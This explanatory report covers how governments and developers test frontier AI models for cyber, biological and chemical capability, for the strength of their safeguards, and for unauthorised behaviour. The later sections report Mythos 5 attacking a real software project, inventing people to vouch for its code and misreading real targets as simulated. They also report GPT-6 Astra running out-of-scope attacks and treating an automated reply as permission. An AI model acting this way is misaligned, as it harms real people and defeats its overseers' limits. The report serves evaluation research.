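AISI meant its next range, Zero Energy, to last, and spent five months on it with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The earlier ranges contained a route planted for the attacker to find, but the builders of Zero Energy planted none and knew of none. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

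On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two AI models had gained control of the research network on a cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's other run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as quoted in Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

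Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The time of just over five hours in many headlines was from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The testers gave the models a goal but no method. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. Ranges with a planted route may have given models less reason to do original research, so the change in behaviour could partly be due to the change in the test.

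A mistake in the set-up makes the result harder to interpret. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a wrongly configured router let them reach internal systems directly. They still had no login details. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs are therefore good evidence of what these models can do from inside a small, well-protected network, but weak evidence of whether they could get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

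### What the ranges leave out

AISI said that its findings on the two Astra models "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*). Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could all improve the result. Testers can therefore confirm that a model is able to complete a task, but they can never be sure that they have seen the most it can do.

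This reasoning applies to the models' ability on the range. It does not make 12 successes out of 12 a minimum success rate against real companies, because the range was also easier than many real targets in some respects:

- Nobody was defending it. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion.
- AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly with the simulation software.
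- The machines lacked the latest security updates, with none from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security.

Some of the simplifications make the attacker's task harder. Zero Energy had no real users who could be tricked into giving away a password, and none of the forgotten old systems found on most networks. For those reasons, a typical hospital might be easier to attack.

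The lack of defenders is probably the most important omission. On the earlier ranges, models were not penalised for setting off alarms. On Zero Energy, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert security team to notice the attack and disconnect the affected machines. A hospital with no security staff on duty overnight might not notice until morning. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now need active defenders because models have become too capable for simpler settings. They add that such tests cost far more to build and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that beats a weak team and then loses to a strong one has not become less dangerous, so evaluators will also have to find a way to keep the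 defence constant across tests.

Tests on real products have had more mixed results than Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These results are compatible with AISI's, because combining weaknesses across a network is a different task from finding a new flaw in a well-made product. But they are a reason not to conclude from Zero Energy that these models can break into anything.

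### Tests that expire before they are useful

AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in that time, so a range that is well beyond the best model when designers start may be within reach when they finish. Designers therefore have to set the difficulty for models that don't exist yet. AISI's failed prediction shows that this is hard even for people who measure the trend themselves.

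A range that models always complete can still serve as a warning, but evaluators can no longer use it to rank the models. The two Astra models differ on Zero Energy only in speed and cost. Both measures are useful, since a fall from $429 to $168 per success means an attacker with a fixed budget could try about two and a half times as many targets. But neither shows how much harder a network either model could have broken into.

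AISI can respond by hardening an existing range, which should take less time than building another. It intends to strengthen the isolation between the networks in its Zero Energy range and to run other companies' models on it. After the Mythos Preview test in April, AISI also said it would add live monitoring and incident response to future ranges, and study how AI-driven searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) and cyber security centre (NCSC), cites AISI's scores but notes that synthetic tests give only a limited understanding of real conditions. It also describes work on using frontier models to defend government systems.

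Tests that become too easy are a particular problem when a rule depends on a score. If a government requires extra precautions for any model that completes a certain cyber range, the rule may cover most new models within a year or so. Executive Order 14409 relies on such a threshold, so the agencies will have to keep revising the benchmark behind it.

### What a classified benchmark adds

The American benchmark is secret for some good reasons. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, whether deliberately or by accident. The NSA can also use what it knows about foreign hackers' methods, or test a model against the defences of a real government network. AISI could not publish a range like that without helping attackers.

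The drawback is that outsiders can't judge whether the tasks are hard enough, the token budget is realistic or the threshold is sensible. Zero Energy shows why this matters. Specialists spent five months on the range, had outside experts check the design and still misconfigured a router in a way that helped the models. Readers could allow for the mistake because AISI published it. A similar fault in a classified test could push a model over the threshold, or a low token budget could keep one under it, and neither the developer's customers nor independent researchers would know. The Federation of American Scientists also criticises the process for including no outside parties with the technical expertise to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. This seems a reasonable compromise, since reviewers with security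 clearance could check the work without publishing the tasks, although the public would still have to trust their judgement.

### What the tests changed

Public warnings are the clearest effect of government cyber tests. The NCSC published advice alongside AISI's Zero Energy result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, though he said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours.

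AISI estimated by then that open-weight models were four to six months behind the best closed ones. Haigh also used this gap to estimate that open models would probably reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, Help Net Security reports. A company testing only its own product could not have made that estimate, though it could prove wrong if the gap changes. Haigh acknowledged that his advice was more urgent but not new, so its benefit depends on whether organisations that ignored it before will follow it now.

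Limits on release are harder to trace to a government test. Anthropic held back Mythos from the public after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, cited those discoveries when he called on AI companies to help build national defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and who pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's independent tests partly support both sides, since Mythos Preview was a real advance on earlier models but a competitor matched its first range result within weeks.

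OpenAI's precautions for Astra followed a similar order. In August 2026, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The company strengthened the model's safeguards, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, AISI's researchers said their findings supported the view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold.

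By the time AISI announced the Zero Energy result, OpenAI had already added safeguards against cyber attacks to the public versions of the models, though the announcement could still prompt a hospital to check its backups. AISI may have had more influence in private. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and a developer can act on a confidential finding without mentioning it.

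## How biological and chemical tests work and what they have found

A full test of whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon would mean making one, so testers measure stand-ins, such as whether the model can answer hard questions about viruses or help an untrained person grow harmless cells. Cyber tests can be more direct, because testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on a cyber range and see whether it succeeds.

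The results can be compared with few real events, because successful biological attacks are extremely rare, whereas criminals attack computer networks every day. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that no AI-enabled attack had happened yet. This rarity is hard to interpret, because a capable model could remove an important obstacle if would-be attackers mostly lack skill, but would make less difference if very few people want to carry out such an attack. Even a skilled attacker would have to obtain materials, sometimes past the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders, and then produce the agent and spread it.

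### Knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse dangerous biological requests, sorts tests by how close they come to real laboratory work. Knowledge questions are the furthest from it and the cheapest to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, and gave them to models and to specialists, most of whom had doctorates. The specialists scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Models first beat the specialists in biology at the start of 2024. The best models later scored about 60 per cent higher than the specialists in biology, which works out at roughly 61 per cent of the marks.

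A high score suggests that an attacker could use the model in place of some expert advice, but not that the attacker could carry out the advice. METR (2026) explains that developers could once help rule out a serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer do that. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an analysis for RAND by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information. Some difficult tasks still show differences between models. Researchers think these tasks are relevant to real risks, and recent models have improved most on them.

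In a test that is closer to practical work, AISI asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. An automated judge marks each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the marks were valid. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

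AISI also compared virology protocols written by people without scientific training, some of whom used a frontier model and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates would be lower. If, say, 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the same odds ratio would imply about 54 per cent of the model group, or 2.7 times the rate. The effect is large by either measure, but it is an effect on the quality of written protocols, not on success in the laboratory.

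Experiments often fail at first, so testers also examine whether a model can work out what went wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the non-profit SecureBio, contains 322 questions of this kind. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts, who each answered only some of the questions, scored 22 per cent on average. Novices using AI models scored 28 per cent, while the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

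The novices' lower score matters because many of these tests are about malicious novices. A model can help them only if they ask useful questions and recognise a good answer. Older models may also account for some of the gap. The novices' score comes from a study by Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers. Participants worked on ten tasks from eight sets of tests, some for up to 13 hours. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate in that study as novices with only the internet.

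Models have a similar lead over experts in AISI's own troubleshooting tests. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than specialists, who got 44 per cent of the marks in biology. From mid-2025 models also did better than specialists on questions with photographs, such as one of bacteria growing in a dish. This removes one obstacle for novices, who may not know how to describe what they see.

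### DualChem

Biology has received most of the attention, partly because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test and the first product of its partnership with CAISSI, the American testing centre. The two had agreed to work together in February 2025, and the government chose the subject. DualChem has 600 questions on areas such as designing and making molecules, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

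Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally scored about 50 per cent, and the best scored about 67 per cent. The reported results include no score for human chemists, so it's hard to say how worrying 67 per cent is. AISI's specialists scored 48 per cent on AISI's own chemistry questions, but those questions were different, so the scores are not comparable.

DualChem also tests judgement, using questions that could come from an ordinary chemist or from someone planning harm. Older tests used openly harmful requests. The models often judged the seriousness of possible misuse differently from experts. They usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve good or bad purposes.

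That isn't necessarily a failure, since a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the models did not weigh the risk of an answer against its benefit. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale AI, expected them to refuse more often when a question combined high risk with low benefit, but they did not.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. Earlier public laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

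The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models, so that the groups would start at a similar level.

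Over eight weeks, participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks:

1. measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
2. keeping human cells alive and growing
3. assembling pieces of DNA
4. producing a harmless virus used in research
5. measuring a quantity of RNA, a molecule related to DNA

Together the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers treated tasks 2 to 4 as the core steps. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

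Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. For example, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance, but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The model group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

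The researchers combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, so that a 10 per cent chance would become about 14 per cent. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance by about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

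Participants' own opinions are consistent with a modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it's easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

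The trial had too few participants for the success rates it produced. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the core sequence. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would probably have missed an increase from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, which would matter to an attacker.

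The trial gave participants a working laboratory and all their supplies, which a real attacker would have to find. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, work at night and practise using the models. Forty per cent of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them troubleshoot. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

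The models are also more than a year old. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a "snapshot" of mid-2025, useful mainly as a baseline for later trials.

The models may have helped so little because the tasks required tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not help much either. Alternatively, the models may have given bad advice, which newer ones might correct.

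Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which seemed to confirm that the others lacked practical skill. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent out of 56.

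This is good evidence that bad advice caused some of the failures. It's less clear how many, because the people who got the materials right may also have been better at laboratory work. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience to stop an attacker.

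Newer models still make mistakes in planning. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 30.6 per cent, on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of designing and planning DNA assembly. It passed 27 per cent of the time when it had to develop a full protocol. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but it missed checks that an experienced biologist would make routinely. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, it solved 36 at least once. An expert could pick out the correct attempt, but a novice might well choose a wrong one. Newer models therefore probably help novices more than models did at the time of the 2025 trial, but nobody has published a comparable trial that shows by how much.

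The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues checked for the same link in growing cells and found none. AISI's report gives no success rates for its studies and no comparison with people working without a model. Heavy users may also have succeeded because they were more determined. AISI's claim is a reason to run more trials, but it doesn't outweigh the published trial.

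### How developers turn evidence into thresholds

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. This is a much lower standard than proof that the models give such help, and it lets a company act on scores from tests of knowledge and troubleshooting without waiting for a laboratory trial. However, the safeguards may block legitimate biologists' questions before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

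Other thresholds require stronger evidence, and their wording affects the outcome. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the language of company safety policies into a test. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited people with some relevant education but no completed degree in the subject, and asked them to plan attacks in the role of an invented extremist. For nuclear scenarios, participants needed no such education.

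One group planned with a model from the start, and a second used only public tools. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second day. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction. But the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A company whose threshold is "gives expert-level instructions" could therefore decide that a model has crossed it. A company whose threshold is "materially increases a novice's ability" could decide from the same results that the model has not crossed it, at least in biology and chemistry.

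A trial's result also depends on what the model is compared with. In November 2026 the developer Reflection published a small trial of its Beam model in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with the open model Kimi K3 rather than with the internet. This is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds to the danger. But if every developer compares its model with the most recent rival, each release may add only a little while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A public body can avoid this by comparing all models with the same fixed baseline. The Beam trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection said its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

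Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, treat known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, the main concern is whether a model helps people with basic training follow methods that experts have already worked out. Protocol tests and novice trials are directly relevant to this. Novel weapons would require new research, so the concern is how much a model adds to the abilities of a team that is already skilled, and novice trials provide very little evidence about that.

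Developers' evidence is weakest for the threshold that concerns help to experts, where the potential harm is greatest. In one Anthropic planning exercise, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI models and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders considered none of the plans fully viable. Evidence on experts is hard to gather because, as METR points out, they are harder to recruit than novices, and it's hard to define success at something nobody has done before.

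Even a clear trial result would not show how much the risk to the public had increased. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. These forecasts are only judgements, but they suggest that danger to the public may rise more slowly than success in the laboratory.

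### What governments can add

Government testers can use secret intelligence about hostile groups to decide which step to concentrate on. If such groups usually fail at making the agent, for example, a model's help with laboratory troubleshooting matters more than its ability to write a good overview.

Governments can also provide laboratories and people. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran an early laboratory pilot with ten of its staff as novices, and AISI has tested model-written protocols in a laboratory. In the DualChem project, Scale AI contributed its knowledge of how to build a test, and the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring experts together.

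Public bodies are also better placed to run slow studies. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do. Safety institutes could run these trials, or companies could fund them jointly. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is a small sum for a government, and METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

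Under this approach, a model may be on the market for months before a trial reveals a problem. That may be tolerable for a closed model, since the developer can strengthen the safeguards later. Nobody can recall an open model, so governments would need to run the trial before release or rely on the quicker tests.

### The case for and against publishing

Publishing detailed results could help attackers choose the best model for a dangerous task and check the steps it gets wrong. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, and Scale AI has kept DualChem's data private so that models can't learn the questions.

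But secrecy makes errors harder to find, as it does with the classified cyber benchmark. Rodriguez and colleagues changed the interpretation of the best-known trial in the field by reading its transcripts and notebooks. If Active Site had released only the headline percentages, lack of hands-on skill might have remained the accepted explanation. Company reports already leave out a lot, and Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found that no model report met a full set of standards for reporting chemical and biological tests.

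Most of what readers need to know is not dangerous to publish, including who took part, what the comparison group could use, which models were involved, how much help the model gave and how uncertain the estimate is. Hong and colleagues published all of this after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks and approved publication. Testing bodies can share the tasks and the models' answers only with a few outside researchers who can check the work.

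## Tests of safeguards and of unauthorised behaviour

A capability evaluation can establish that a model is able to break into a hospital's network. Safeguard tests check whether a malicious user could get the model to use that ability, and behaviour tests check whether the model would use it in ways nobody authorised. A model can pass the behaviour tests but still help anyone who finds the right jailbreak. It may also refuse every criminal request and still take unauthorised actions while doing a legitimate job.

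### Measuring a safeguard

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Testers send the model a fixed set of requests, often worded to get around its refusals, and count how many it refuses. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and an attacker who fails can try again. If ten requests each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 59 per cent. The actual chance could differ, because real attempts aren't independent and developers look out for people who keep trying. OpenAI, for example, sets stricter limits for accounts that it considers higher risk.

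AISI also measures how much effort an attacker needs. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests to the same model. They look for one that makes the model answer almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. A novice would probably take far longer than an expert. However, the time applies only to the first person to find the jailbreak, since anyone they share it with can skip the search.

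Testers also need to know how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests, because these refusals make the model less useful to ordinary users. Suppose a classifier blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests and only 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that 100 of a million requests are harmful. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful. The time testers take to find a jailbreak doesn't measure these mistaken refusals, and a developer could increase it just by blocking more requests of every kind.

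The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse may be easier to block in subjects where the information has few harmless uses. It is difficult to block in cyber security because a hospital's security team may ask the same questions about a flaw as a gang that wants to exploit it.

### How jailbreak effort has changed

By its first trends report, in December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In one comparison of two leading models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get answers to biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The expert could use an already public weakness against the first model but needed a new attack for the second.

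The UK government described this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations. That description is generous, because the comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies, an AISI researcher, gives a less reassuring comparison within a single model in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Some recent models from other developers still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks.

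Safeguards do not improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in these scores accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences. If so, a developer can fix a bad result on a safeguard test by putting in more effort, so the test can change the developer's behaviour in a way that a capability test can't.

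In 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a skilled attacker could, in some circumstances, have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws and found otherwise only after further analysis, so a shorter test might have missed the danger. OpenAI presents the work as an example of outside testing that leads to quick repairs.

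The hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard may become a less useful measure of its strength as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can do the same, the cost of computing time may matter more than expert time, and a safeguard that once took seven hours to defeat could provide less protection than people would expect from that figure.

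Even imperfect safeguards can delay misuse and give hospitals time to repair their systems. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It ends when a less protected model catches up, and open-weight models take only a few months to do so on cyber tasks.

### Chinese open-weight models

The American centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and has since assessed other Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3. Its joint assessment with AISI in July 2026 tested Kimi K3's cyber ability and placed it behind the leading closed American models. An open-weight model's ability matters more than its refusals, because anyone who has downloaded the model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. Davies says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

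Comparing the refusals of a Chinese open model with those of an American closed one is useful to a company choosing a model for its staff or customers, because it indicates what an ordinary user could get from each without modifying it. The comparison doesn't indicate how well either country's models protect against a determined attacker, who would modify the open model first.

The American centre's mandate includes promoting American companies, so its findings that a Chinese rival is weaker or less safe need more outside checking than most findings do. AISI's participation makes the Kimi K3 result more credible. The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that trails the leaders can still be good enough for a criminal gang, which can use it without any safeguards.

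### Counting actions that nobody requested

Testers of unauthorised behaviour have to separate what a model can do from what it does unprompted. AISI tested models' ability to self-replicate, or copy themselves to other computers, on simplified tasks such as obtaining computing power. The best model in early 2023 succeeded at less than 5 per cent of the tasks, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. At that time, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

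To count unrequested actions, testers first define what the model is allowed to do. They then run the task many times and use automated searches and human reviewers to find actions outside that limit in the records. The total depends on whether they count every forbidden step, every run that contains one, or only complete attacks, since one long attack can include many forbidden steps.

AISI's best-known figures come from an exercise that it didn't design as a behaviour test. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge in order to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Internet access was on and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found actions directed at real people or organisations that the testers had not authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected runs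 for its own model, Mythos 5, which makes it possible to separate the results:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of 8 per cent combines 21 per cent for Mythos 5, 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so misbehaviour in 9 runs doesn't mean the model began misbehaving nine separate times.

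The instructions also left room for misunderstanding. According to OpenAI, AISI had identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but had not explained how they could use the internet. A mistake in some prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge by the intended route. These problems can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent went out of bounds despite having the instructions it needed.

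### Why Mythos 5 carried on

AISI and Anthropic each investigated by returning the model to the same situation. Anthropic replayed the attempt from one point in the record and measured how often different models went on to attack. Mythos 5 did so in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83 per cent is much higher than the 21 per cent in the original runs because every replay started from a point that most of those runs never reached. The replay rates are therefore useful for comparing how models behave in that situation, but they do not measure how often models get into it.

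AISI's team built simulated versions of the test and either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would cause harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This suggests that questioning an agent is not a reliable way to predict how it will behave.

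The model's reasoning often included the claim that its targets were part of the simulation, supported by invalid arguments. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The reasoning also never included the opposite mistake, that a simulated target was real, which genuine confusion would probably have produced at least sometimes.

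Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the setting as simulated.

### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next published test of this kind took place entirely inside a simulation. It looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed one against targets outside the scope of its task:

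| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The developer's cyber classifiers were off, so these rates are not for the public versions of the models. Completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to break the rules, so GPT-5.5 may have completed fewer attacks partly because it was worse at hacking. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, including creating fake identities to deceive developers.

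To check whether Astra had misunderstood the task, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so clearer instructions do not reliably prevent this behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. Asking for permission is an improvement in one respect, because it gives a person the chance to refuse. But a company that leaves agents working overnight may have nobody there to answer, and a vague automatic reply would then be worse than a firm refusal.

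In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. It was also significantly less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results could be right, since Astra may behave better in ordinary work but worse when its task is to hack something and the permitted route is difficult. OpenAI's results are more relevant to a hospital that wants an agent to sort appointments, and AISI's to one that wants an agent to test its network security.

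### When a test reaches real people

In the July test, AISI removed the developers' classifiers, gave the models a hard hacking task and connected them to the internet, so the agents could reach the public without having to escape from anything. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The team had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

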